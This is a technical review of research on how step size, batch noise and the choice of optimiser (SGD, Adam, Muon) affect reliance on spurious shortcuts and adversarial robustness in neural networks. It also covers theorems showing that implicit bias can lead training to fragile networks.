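In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues built training sets with known shortcuts. In one, each digit's colour matched its class in 97.5% of the training images. In another, each image showed a bright digit that predicted the label imperfectly beside a dimmer one that predicted it perfectly. They measured accuracy on test images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Unless they were testing other schedules,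 they kept the step size constant and trained until the network classified every training image correctly, which removes some of the difference in training length.

Accuracy on these test sets rose with the step size across several architectures. Barsbey and colleagues report that the choice of step size could change accuracy by up to about 50 points. On the coloured digits, the choice mattered more for larger networks. The gap between the best and worst step sizes was about 4 points for a fully connected network, 23 for an 18-layer residual network and 31 for a 50-layer one. The comparison stops at step sizes where training diverges or accuracy collapses, so the benefit has a limit.

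Barsbey and colleagues obtained similar results with a pretrained image transformer on photographs of faces and birds, using AdamW. In ordinary image classification on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, networks trained with larger step sizes relied less on the background. To measure this, they estimated how much each pixel contributed to the prediction and used a separate model to mark the background pixels. Both the estimates and the markings are approximate, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the datasets with known shortcuts.

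### Two explanations for the effect

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit to confident mistakes early in training. Networks tend to learn simple shortcuts before more complex core features, so at first they correctly classify the examples that fit the shortcuts and misclassify those that conflict with them. Large steps make the weights and scores grow quickly, so the mistakes soon become very confident.

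Suppose a model relies only on the shortcut and gives a score of size k in favour of the class the shortcut indicates. With logistic loss, an example that follows the shortcut has loss log(1 + e^(−k)), and one that conflicts with it has loss log(1 + e^k). If 2.5% of the examples conflict, 39 examples follow the shortcut for each one that conflicts.

| Score size k | Loss when the shortcut is right | Loss when it is wrong | Share of total loss from conflicting examples |
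|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.049 | 3.049 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 95% |

The gradients from the two groups with respect to k cancel at k = ln 39 ≈ 3.7. If a large step carries the score past that point, the conflicting examples dominate the gradient, and the next step reduces the model's reliance on the shortcut. With small steps, the scores grow more slowly and this correction is weaker. A network can then keep the shortcut and memorise the few conflicting images separately.

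In the experiments, accuracy without the shortcut correlated strongly with the peak share of a batch's loss that came from conflicting examples during training. This fits the explanation, but the step size could affect both quantities without one causing the other. Barsbey and colleagues say their account is incomplete.

Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, give gradient noise a larger role. They find that both smaller batches and larger steps reduce reliance on shortcuts, and they prove that SGD suppresses dependence on spurious features in linear models. Full-batch gradient descent lacks this benefit and may even increase reliance on shortcuts. They report that SGD's benefit extends to deep networks on several benchmarks.

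Smith and colleagues' modified loss, which penalises differences between batch gradients, suggests how this could work. When a model uses the shortcut, examples that follow it and examples that do not produce conflicting gradients, which increase the penalty. The penalty is zero if the model fits every example with the core feature alone, because all the gradients are then zero. Among otherwise similar solutions, the penalty would therefore favour the core feature, and more strongly at a larger η/B.

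The calculation above uses only the proportion of conflicting examples, so large steps can make scores overshoot with any batch size. If full-batch gradient descent with equally large steps gives no benefit, the first explanation, overshooting, cannot be the whole cause. *The Silent Helper* also reports that stronger implicit regularisation improves accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples by more than better overall generalisation would explain.

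SGD does not avoid shortcuts in every setting. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a theoretical counterexample in a model where the label depends on a combination of inputs rather than on any single one. This need not contradict the experiments, because they compare SGD at different settings and don't show that it always prefers the core feature.

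### Why resisting shortcuts is not resisting attacks

A test for spurious correlations changes which images the network is tested on, for example by showing cows on sand. An adversarial attack searches for the most damaging small change to each image. Robustness to spurious correlations depends on which features the network uses, while adversarial robustness depends on how far those features have to change before the prediction flips. Barsbey and colleagues state that they use "robustness" only for spurious correlations.

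The two can even conflict. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and each input has two features. The core feature is always 0.1y. The shortcut is +1 or −1 and matches y in 97.5% of the training examples, but in only half of the test examples. Compare two linear classifiers:

| Classifier | Test accuracy | Test accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature only, weights (10, 0) | 100% | 0% |
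| Shortcut only, weights (0, 1) | 50% | 50% |

The first classifier makes no errors without an attack, but it relies on a feature so faint that changing it by slightly more than 0.1 reverses every prediction. The second is useless on the test set, yet the attack cannot flip any of its predictions because that would require changing the shortcut by 1. If a larger step size moved a network from the second solution to the first, it would improve robustness to spurious correlations but eliminate robustness to this attack.

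Features in real data may not differ in strength this way. If the shortcut were a faint texture and the core feature a bold outline, a model that dropped the shortcut could be both harder to attack and more accurate when the shortcut is missing. So whether dropping the shortcut helps against attacks depends on the data, and accuracy without the shortcut does not predict it.

### Language models

Watts and colleagues provide indirect evidence about large steps in language models. Their experiments on forgetting rely on the quadratic approximation that, where the gradient is close to zero, a small change Δ in the weights raises the original loss by about ½‖Δ‖²κ, where κ is the curvature along Δ.

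Watts and colleagues pretrained models at several peak step sizes, then fine-tuned each one on computer code with step sizes from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻². They compared the models' best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. Larger peak steps in pretraining consistently gave better trade-offs. This held with two step-size schedules, even at peak values above the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss.

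They also trained models with SAM, which searches for flat regions directly. In a 60-million-parameter model, fine-tuning on code raised the original loss by 0.1 after SAM pretraining and by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining, at the same final loss on the code. SAM models also forgot less than ordinary models with the same pretraining loss, so slower learning does not explain the benefit. In a billion-parameter model, a late phase of SAM training cut forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 40% after compressing the weights to four bits. These larger tests measured the effect of SAM, not of larger steps.

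Larger steps generally went with greater robustness in the image experiments, but during fine-tuning they may make a model easier to attack. A larger fine-tuning step usually moves the weights farther, and under the formula, forgetting at a given curvature grows with the square of that distance. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning could weaken that training. This is only an inference from the formula, since the experiments on forgetting measured the loss on general text rather than refusals.

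The pretraining results also don't show that large steps make a model harder to manipulate through its inputs. An adversarial prompt, written to get a reply the model would normally refuse to give, leaves the weights unchanged. Ma and Ying's argument links changes in the weights to changes in the input, but it requires an exact fit to the training data and covers only small shifts in continuous inputs. Language models do not fit their training text exactly, and an attacker can replace whole words. The step-size comparisons also used AdamW and models of at most 150 million parameters, far smaller than those people use as chatbots.

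## Are models trained with SGD more robust than those trained with Adam?

Among image classifiers trained without adversarial examples, those trained with SGD usually withstand small attacks better than equally accurate ones trained with Adam or RMSProp. In the broadest comparison, SGD gave higher accuracy under attack on all seven image datasets, by 2 to 26 percentage points. The advantage is less consistent when researchers choose the step size for robustness instead of clean accuracy. Even the SGD networks fail under perturbations of the size usually tested. In linear models, adaptive methods can put weight on input directions that the training data leave unconstrained, which makes the models easier to attack.

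### How Adam and RMSProp scale each step

SGD multiplies every coordinate of the gradient by the same step size. Adam and RMSProp are adaptive methods, which scale each weight's step by the recent size of its own gradient. Apart from a correction to the first few steps, Adam updates a weight w with gradient g as follows:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m/(√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSProp uses the gradient g in place of m. If one weight's gradient stays at 1 and another's at 0.001, SGD moves the first weight 1,000 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about η per step.

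With β₁ = β₂ = 0, the averages use only the current gradient g, and with ε = 0 the fraction becomes g/|g|. The result is sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by exactly η in the direction that lowers the loss. It rarely works well for deep networks, but Ma and colleagues use it as a stand-in for Adam and RMSProp because its path is easier to analyse. The comparison no longer holds when gradients are far smaller than ε, which is 10⁻⁸ by default. Adam then divides every average by nearly ε and behaves like SGD with momentum.

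### Tests on seven datasets

Ma and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and an 18-layer residual network on five other datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Caltech101 (objects in about a hundred categories) and Imagenette (ten classes from ImageNet). For each optimiser, they tried a wide range of step sizes and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. They trained for 200 epochs without weight decay or batch normalisation, and used SGD without momentum. Their attacks come from Croce and Hein's work on AutoAttack, so gradient masking is less of a concern than in the batch-size experiments.

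The table gives averages over three runs, in the order SGD / Adam / RMSProp.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack size | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% / 99.1% / 98.9% | 0.1 | 31.5% / 8.8% / 7.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.2% / 91.0% / 91.2% | 0.03 | 22.3% / 5.3% / 16.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.2% / 90.7% / 90.5% | 2/255 | 21.3% / 13.9% / 14.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.8% / 61.1% / 60.4% | 2/255 | 5.6% / 2.5% / 3.5% |
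| SVHN | 96.1% / 96.5% / 96.4% | 2/255 | 49.8% / 47.5% / 46.3% |
| Caltech101 | 70.8% / 72.3% / 73.8% | 2/255 | 27.9% / 22.0% / 1.9% |
| Imagenette | 89.4% / 89.8% / 89.8% | 2/255 | 14.3% / 6.2% / 6.2% |

Adam was slightly more accurate than SGD on clean images in six of the seven datasets, but SGD was more robust in all seven. The ℓ2 attacks mostly gave the same ranking. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 size of 0.2, accuracy was 37.6% for SGD, 29.6% for Adam and 25.5% for RMSProp. One exception was the weakest ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-100, where RMSProp kept 28.9% accuracy and SGD 28.5%. Random noise sometimes produced larger gaps than the attacks. With Gaussian noise of variance 0.05 on Imagenette, SGD kept 67.2% accuracy, Adam 29.1% and RMSProp 28.3%.

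The advantage holds only for very small perturbations. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, half the size that researchers usually test, models trained with any of the three optimisers had less than 1% accuracy.

Further runs tested whether other settings could explain the gap:

- Adding momentum of 0.9 to SGD made little difference. Accuracy at 2/255 went from 21.3% to 20.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 14.3% to 17.8% on Imagenette. Adam's running average of gradients is therefore unlikely to be what makes it less robust.
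- Batch normalisation lowered robustness for every optimiser. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SGD kept 9.1% with it, while Adam and RMSProp each kept 3.8%. Turning on batch normalisation thus cost SGD more accuracy under attack than switching to Adam did.
- On spoken words from the Speech Commands dataset, clean accuracy was about 85% for all three. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.01 reduced it to 70.0% for SGD, 60.7% for Adam and 59.6% for RMSProp. All three used a starting step size of 0.1, which is unusually large for adaptive methods, so this comparison may be unfair to them.

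The evidence from vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, is much weaker. Ma and colleagues took a transformer pretrained with Adam, froze its encoder and trained only the classification head on Imagenette with each optimiser. Under an ℓ∞ attack of 1/255, accuracy fell from over 99% to 1.3% with SGD, 0.7% with Adam and 0.8% with RMSProp. Most of the network was identical in the three cases, so the results are weak evidence of how the optimiser affects a transformer trained from scratch.

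The main experiments compare three well-tuned training recipes, but they do not isolate the effect of adaptive scaling. The chosen step sizes ranged from 0.05 to 0.3 for SGD and from 0.0002 to 0.001 for the adaptive methods. Step size affects robustness within SGD, so some of the robustness gap between optimisers could depend on the step size that worked best for each.

### Frequencies that the labels do not require

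Ma and colleagues attribute the difference in robustness to parts of an image that a classifier does not need. A discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading at low frequencies to fine checkerboards at high ones. Most of a natural image's energy (the sum of the squared amplitudes of these patterns) is at low frequencies.

To find out which patterns matter, they removed some from the training images and tested on unaltered images. One experiment removed the patterns with the smallest amplitudes, and another removed those with the highest frequencies. Accuracy hardly fell in either case, even with more than half of the patterns gone. They call the removed patterns irrelevant frequencies. The experiments show that a network can do without these frequencies, although they might still contain some information about the label.

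Ordinary training constrains how a network uses the patterns it needs, because mistakes in using them raise the loss. It puts much less constraint on how the network uses irrelevant frequencies. Two networks can therefore agree on clean images but react differently when a perturbation changes those frequencies.

To check this, Ma and colleagues divided the spectrum into ten bands with equal numbers of patterns and added Gaussian noise of the same strength to one band at a time. Noise in the lowest band hurt all the networks about equally. In higher bands, its effect on SGD networks quickly shrank towards zero, while networks trained with Adam or RMSProp often stayed sensitive. On CIFAR-100, the Adam and RMSProp networks were especially vulnerable to noise in the sixth to eighth bands. The test shows at which frequencies the networks differ in sensitivity, but not that adaptive steps cause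 the difference, and it uses random noise instead of attacks.

### Why sign descent uses directions that the data leave free

A linear model with one training example shows how the steps themselves could cause the difference. Let x = (1, 0.1), with target output 1 and squared loss, and start both weights at zero. The gradient is always a multiple of x. With small steps, the two methods end as follows:

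- Gradient descent moves along x and stops at (0.990, 0.099). The norm of these weights is 0.995.
- Sign descent moves both weights by the same amount and stops at (0.909, 0.909), where the norm is 1.286.

Both models output 1 on x, but shifting the output by 0.5 takes an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5/0.995 = 0.50 for the model trained with gradient descent and only 0.5/1.286 = 0.39 for the one trained with sign descent. The sign descent model has an extra weight component of 0.81 along the direction (−0.1, 1), where gradient descent puts no weight. This direction is at right angles to x, so the extra component doesn't affect the training output. Adam and RMSProp reach the same point as sign descent if ε is negligible, because the second weight's gradient is always a tenth of the first's and dividing by √v cancels that factor.

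Ma and colleagues analyse a case with three input values and three frequencies, the highest of which never occurs in the data. For a linear model with weights w that fits such data perfectly, the expected squared-error loss under the worst ℓ2 perturbation of size ε is ½ε²‖w‖². Any weight on the missing frequency therefore makes the model more vulnerable. Gradient descent leaves that weight at its starting value, but sign descent can change it. Each frequency's pattern spans more than one input value, so making the steps for all three input values equal in size can add a component along the missing frequency.

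In their simulation, the correct weights for the two useful frequencies were 5 and 10, and all weights started near zero. The loss under attack was 14.6% higher after sign descent than after gradient descent, which implies that sign descent left a weight of about 4.3 on a frequency that never appeared in the data. They show that sign descent always does worse in this setting if the weights start near zero and the lowest frequency has more than three times the energy of the next.

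Gradient descent also has a weakness, because it leaves the random starting weights on unused frequencies unchanged. The loss under attack therefore grows with the number and variance of these weights. Starting the weights at zero avoids this in a linear model, but it would stop most deep networks from learning.

### From weight norms to deep networks

In a deep network, the closest equivalent of the weight norm is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change to its input. Computing it exactly is intractable, so Ma and colleagues multiplied the largest magnification factors of the layers to get an upper bound.

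SGD had the lowest bound on all seven datasets. On Caltech101, the bound was 18.5 for SGD, 26.2 for Adam and 45.8 for RMSProp. But differences in the bound are a poor guide to differences in robustness. On CIFAR-100, the bounds for SGD, Adam and RMSProp were close, at 40.4, 41.9 and 41.7, while accuracy averaged over noise and attacks was 56%, 45% and 48%. A prediction counted as correct if the true class was among the top five.

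The bound is loose. Like geometric complexity, it changes when the last layer's weights are rescaled, even if the decision boundary stays the same. The measurements are consistent with the linear explanation but don't establish that it accounts for the robustness gap in deep networks.

### Each optimiser protects against a different attack

The linear example would look different with another kind of attack. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, derive the general rule from steepest descent. A steepest descent method chooses the step v that minimises

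∇L·v + ½‖v‖²,

and its behaviour depends on which norm measures the step. With the ℓ2 norm, the method is gradient descent. With the ℓ∞ norm, it is sign descent, except that the step also scales with the size of the gradient. With the ℓ1 norm, it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient.

Suppose a linear model can classify all the training examples correctly, and the loss is exponential. An earlier theorem by Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues shows that steepest descent with suitably small steps then approaches the classifier with the smallest weights, measured in the method's own norm, among those that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. An example's distance to the boundary, measured in the attack's norm, is its score divided by the dual norm of the weights. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are each other's duals, and ℓ2 is its own dual.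 Faghri and colleagues conclude that sign descent gives the best possible protection of the training examples against ℓ1 attacks, gradient descent against ℓ2 attacks and coordinate descent against ℓ∞ attacks.

In the single-example problem, the methods reach the same directions with squared loss. The table gives the perturbation size needed to shift the output by 0.5. An ℓ1 limit caps the total size of the changes, so the best ℓ1 attack on a linear model changes only the input with the largest weight.

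| Method | Weights | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | (0.909, 0.909) | 0.550 | 0.389 | 0.275 |
| Gradient descent | (0.990, 0.099) | 0.505 | 0.502 | 0.459 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Of the three methods, sign descent is the most robust to ℓ1 attacks and the least robust to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. If Adam behaves like sign descent, it should compare better with SGD when an attacker makes large changes to a few pixels. Ma and colleagues tested only noise, ℓ2 attacks and ℓ∞ attacks, so their results do not show whether Adam is less robust to every kind of perturbation.

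Faghri and colleagues confirmed the three pairings on synthetic data with more input dimensions than examples. The differences between methods grew as the ratio of dimensions to examples increased. They also proved that a vanishingly small penalty on a chosen norm of the weights leads to the same classifier as the matching optimiser. So in a linear model, a penalty can take the place of the optimiser in determining which classifier is learned, and even a little weight decay could affect a comparison of optimisers.

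The architecture can also change which attacks an optimiser protects against best. In a two-layer linear convolutional network, gradient descent gives the best protection against attacks that limit the size of the change at each frequency, rather than against ordinary ℓ2 attacks. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) reports a similar dependence on architecture in non-linear networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Sign descent generalised better in networks whose output scales with a fixed power of their weights, while gradient descent generalised better in convolutional networks with bias terms. The difference in the convolutional networks grew with fewer training examples or larger perturbations. A result for linear models therefore does not predict which optimiser will make a given deep network more robust.

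### Choosing the step size for robustness

*Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2020) gives an extreme theoretical case, based on a classification problem from Ashia Wilson and colleagues (2017). The first feature equals the label, +1 or −1, and the next two are always 1. Each training example also has features that are nonzero only in that example. There is one such feature if the label is positive and five if it is negative. When the weights start at zero, adaptive methods give the same size of weight to every feature that is nonzero in at least one training example, while SGD puts most of the weight on the first feature.

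With 50 training examples of each class, a correctly classified test example is about 0.17 from the adaptive model's boundary in ℓ2 distance and 0.01 in ℓ∞ distance. (The ℓ2 formula printed in the paper gives 0.18 because it counts the fivefold features inconsistently.) For SGD, the distances are about 1 and 0.25. More training examples bring more private features, so the adaptive model's distances shrink towards zero while SGD's stay nearly constant. However, the adaptive model labels every new example positive, whereas the optimisers gave almost equal clean accuracy in the experiments of Ma and colleagues.

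Khoury's own experiments gave more mixed results. He trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, and chose each optimiser's settings for the highest robustness on held-out images. He measured robustness as accuracy under attack, averaged over perturbation sizes from zero to a fixed maximum, so a perfect score is 1. He attacked the networks with PGD, using several step sizes and restarts, and with a method that needs no gradients. He also tested Adagrad, an older adaptive method that divides each gradient by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients.

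| Natural training | SGD | SGD with momentum | Adam | RMSProp | Adagrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

An adaptive method did best in two of the four comparisons. RMSProp had the largest lead over the next-best optimiser, under ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST. At ε = 0.2, it kept 22% accuracy, while Adam kept 7%.

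Khoury probably disagrees with Ma and colleagues partly because they chose settings differently. Tuning Adam for clean accuracy may lead to a less robust step size than tuning it for robustness. But choosing the settings that score highest under attack can also favour models that make the attack fail without being robust, although the gradient-free attack partly guards against this. Khoury also reports only one final model for each setting, so differences of 0.02 could be chance. The three-run averages of Ma and colleagues are better evidence about usual practice, in which people tune for clean accuracy.

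### Optimisers in adversarial training

Adversarial training directly penalises sensitivity to the input, so it should leave less for the optimiser to decide. Khoury proves this for linear regression with ℓ2 perturbations. Except at one particular value of ε, the worst-case loss has a single global minimum, which lies in the span of the training inputs. Any optimiser that reaches the minimum therefore finds the same model. In the example with x = (1, 0.1), the worst-case loss is

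½(|w·x − 1| + ε‖w‖)².

For any positive ε up to about 1, the worst-case loss is lowest at (0.990, 0.099), the weights that gradient descent found without adversarial training. The sign-descent weights (0.909, 0.909) also make the first term zero, but their larger norm gives a higher worst-case loss. The theorem does not cover ℓ∞ perturbations or deep networks.

In deep networks on MNIST, the differences shrank but did not disappear. SGD, with or without momentum, was best or tied for best in all four of Khoury's comparisons under adversarial training.

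| Adversarial training | SGD | SGD with momentum | Adam | RMSProp | Adagrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The gap at a single perturbation size can be larger than the gap in these averages. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the size used in training, SGD with momentum kept 45% accuracy and RMSProp kept 34%. Khoury searched fewer settings for adversarial training because each run took about ten times as long, so a better step size for RMSProp might narrow that gap.

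A later experiment also favored SGD. *Generalist++* (2025) trains separate learners on clean images, ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 attacks, and combines them into one model. Using Adam for either adversarial learner noticeably lowered accuracy under AutoAttack. The best balance came from using Adam for the clean-image learner and SGD for the other two. Adam's initial step size was 0.0001, which may not have been its best value for adversarial training.

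*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) extends the comparison to AdamW and Muon. Muon operates on the update for a whole weight matrix. This update can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and Σ contains the singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches different directions. Muon replaces it with approximately UVᵀ, which sets all the singular values to 1. Across several datasets and architectures, Muon was much more robust than AdamW and in many settings competitive with SGD. On vision transformers, it fell behind SGD but was more stable than AdamW, more robust, or both. This is more direct evidence about transformers than the frozen-encoder test, but it covers only adversarial training.

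The paper attributes Muon's advantage over AdamW to better control of the weight matrices' largest stretching factors, which often grow unstably under AdamW. Ma and colleagues multiplied these factors to bound the Lipschitz constant. Muon and Adam may also differ in which solution they approach, as they do in the linear example. With a single output, the weight matrix has one row, so Muon only rescales the gradient. It therefore moves along x and approaches (0.990, 0.099), as gradient descent does, while Adam approaches (0.909, 0.909).

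With several outputs, exact orthogonalisation still adds no weight in input directions that never occur in the data, but it enlarges updates along directions that are only weakly present, such as high frequencies in natural images. The linear argument therefore explains why Muon might be more robust than Adam, but it can't be used to predict whether Muon will match SGD.

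## Can SGD converge to a fragile model when a robust one exists?

Gradient-based training can converge to a fragile network even when a robust one of similar size exists. Theorists have proved this for two-layer ReLU networks trained on well-separated clusters of data by gradient flow, which has no noise and infinitely small steps. The trained networks classify new data correctly, yet a single small perturbation fools them on almost every input. There is less evidence on training with finite steps and mini-batches, but it suggests the same result. A different activation function or more detailed labels can lead to a robust network instead.

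### What training does after it fits the data

In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c (c² for a two-layer ReLU network without an output bias). So once such a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all its weights lowers the logistic or cross-entropy loss without changing any prediction.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that gradient flow then drives the loss to zero and the weight norm to infinity. The norm grows slowly, and after training time T, a two-layer network has a norm of order √(log T) and a loss of order 1/(T log T).

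Only the direction of the weights affects the predictions, so robustness depends on where that direction settles. With exponential loss, an example with score q on the correct side enters the gradient with weight e^(−q). A score of 10 therefore counts about 148 times as much as a score of 15, and training mostly raises the lowest scores. For a two-layer network, the normalised margin is the lowest score divided by the squared weight norm. Lyu and Li show that a smoothed version of it never decreases, and that the weights approach the direction of a stationary point of this problem:

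minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1, and f(xᵢ) is the network's output. Here "stationary" means that θ satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. These require θ to be a sum of the gradients yᵢ∇f(xᵢ) with non-negative coefficients, and only examples with a score of exactly 1 may have a non-zero coefficient. In a linear model, the conditions single out the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin, the norm bias described in the last section. In a network, a KKT point need not have the largest possible normalised margin.

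### A wide margin in weight space, a close boundary in input space

For fully connected ReLU networks, the normalised margin is a lower bound on the ℓ2 distance from any training example to the decision boundary. Lyu and Li therefore suggested that longer training could make networks more robust, and saw noticeable improvements in robustness on both training and test data. But the true distance can be far larger than the bound, so a network with a larger normalised margin than another may still have a closer decision boundary.

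Suppose the data have d = 10,000 dimensions and form k = 100 clusters, half labelled +1 and half −1. The cluster centres μⱼ are orthogonal and have norm √d = 100. Centres with opposite labels lie √(2d) ≈ 141 apart, so a classifier could tolerate perturbations of up to about 71 at every centre.

The linear classifier that averages all the centres has weights w = (1/d) Σ yⱼμⱼ. Its score at each centre is exactly the label, because the centres are orthogonal to each other. The norm of w is √(k/d) = 0.1, so the boundary is only √(d/k) = 10 away. An attack of that size reaches the boundary by removing 1% of the input's own centre, adding 1% of every centre with the opposite label and subtracting 1% of every other centre with the same label. Each of these 100 changes lowers the score for the correct label by 0.01, so together they bring it to zero.

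A two-layer ReLU network can classify the centres in several ways. Every network in the table gives each centre a score of +1 or −1, and each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are balanced to minimise the total norm.

| Network | Squared weight norm | Normalised margin | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons, one for each label's average centre | 0.28 | 3.5 | 10 |
| One neuron per cluster, no bias | 2 | 0.5 | 14 |
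| One neuron per cluster, with a bias | 200 | 0.005 | 50 |

Ranking the networks by normalised margin reverses their ranking by robustness. In the last network, the neuron for cluster j computes max(2μⱼ·x/d − 1, 0). It stays off unless the input contains more than half of centre j, so 1% of each opposite centre has no effect. But the bias counts towards the weight norm, and a bias of −1 is very large next to incoming weights with a total length of 0.02.

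*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) compares the second and third kinds of network in the extreme case of d orthogonal data points. With d = 10,000, the distances are about 1.4 without a bias and 50 with one.

### What the theorems prove

These examples show only that the two goals can conflict. Vardi and colleagues proved that training ends on the fragile side for m training points of norm √d that are nearly orthogonal. They require m to be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest inner product between two points in absolute value. For exactly orthogonal points in 10,000 dimensions, that allows 3,333 examples. If a fixed share of the points has each label, then:

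- Some network with m hidden neurons fits the data and tolerates perturbations proportional to √d at every training point.
- At every KKT point, a single vector of size at most proportional to √(d/m) flips the prediction on every training example, with its sign chosen according to the label.

The second statement holds for any width and any starting weights, as long as gradient flow reaches a low enough loss. Extra neurons therefore don't help, even though the robust network needs many of them.

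The theorem covers only training examples, and requires fewer of them than input dimensions. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed both limits by studying k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of norm √d and Gaussian spread σ ≤ 1 in each coordinate. About k ln²d training examples are enough, or roughly 8,500 in the example above. The paper proves that every KKT point classifies new data accurately, yet a perturbation of order √(d/k) along Σ yⱼμⱼ flips almost every prediction. A network with one neuron per cluster tolerates perturbations of more than √d/8 when d is large. The perturbation that flips predictions depends only on the data, so it transfers between networks, as adversarial examples often do in practice.

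Trained networks resemble the averaging classifier because of the KKT conditions, which make each hidden neuron's incoming weights a weighted sum of training inputs. Frei and colleagues show that the clusters' total contributions to the neurons with positive output weights are all of the same order, and that the same holds for the neurons with negative output weights. The network is therefore sensitive to movement along all k centres at once, although an input from one cluster can be classified using a single centre.

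The assumptions are demanding at realistic sizes. Frei and colleagues require

k(p + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10,

where p is now the largest inner product between two centres in absolute value. With 100 orthogonal clusters in 10,000 dimensions, σ can be at most about 0.0024, which makes each cluster almost a point. With σ = 1, the condition requires more than 8 billion dimensions. The theorem shows that the fragility can come from training rather than from the data or the architecture, but it doesn't show that this is the main cause in image classifiers.

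### Would finer labels help?

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analyse the training itself rather than its limit. They run full-batch gradient descent with a finite step size η on orthogonal clusters, starting from small random weights and training only the first layer. They prove that after a number of steps of order 1/η, all neurons with positive output weights have approximately the same incoming weights, which are proportional to the sum of the positive clusters' centres. Neurons with negative output weights learn the sum of the negative clusters' centres. Accuracy on new data is then nearly perfect, but accuracy under perturbations of order √(d/k) is almost zero.

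This happens because the labels don't require the network to distinguish clusters of the same class. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict which of the k clusters each example belongs to, then merged its predictions into the original two classes. With cluster labels, gradient descent provably makes each group of neurons learn one cluster centre. The merged classifier tolerates perturbations of order √d, the largest possible up to a constant factor.

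Finer labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct a network in which the neuron for cluster j has weights equal to μⱼ plus the sum of all centres with the same label. The network identifies every cluster correctly and has almost zero loss, but it is still fragile to perturbations of order √(d/k). Gradient descent does not converge to this solution, so its implicit bias helps robustness here.

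The proof assumes d is at least of order k¹⁰ and η is at most of order 1/d². Ignoring constants, ten clusters would require 10¹⁰ dimensions and a step size of 10⁻²⁰. Simulations with 3,072 dimensions and η = 0.001 showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues also trained 18-layer residual networks to separate odd from even digits on MNIST and five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. On these two-class tasks, networks trained on all ten labels were more robust to ℓ2 PGD attacks than networks trained on two labels.

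Ten labels are not enough to make a network robust, however. The CIFAR-10 networks of Ma and colleagues also learned from ten labels and still failed under small ℓ∞ attacks. Each class may contain many distinct patterns that the labels do not separate, but the experiments do not test this.

### An activation that favours single clusters

*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) keeps the two-class labels but changes the activation. Its polynomial ReLU raises a neuron's positive input to the power p, then divides the result by the length of the incoming weights raised to the power p − 1. With p = 1, it is the ordinary ReLU.

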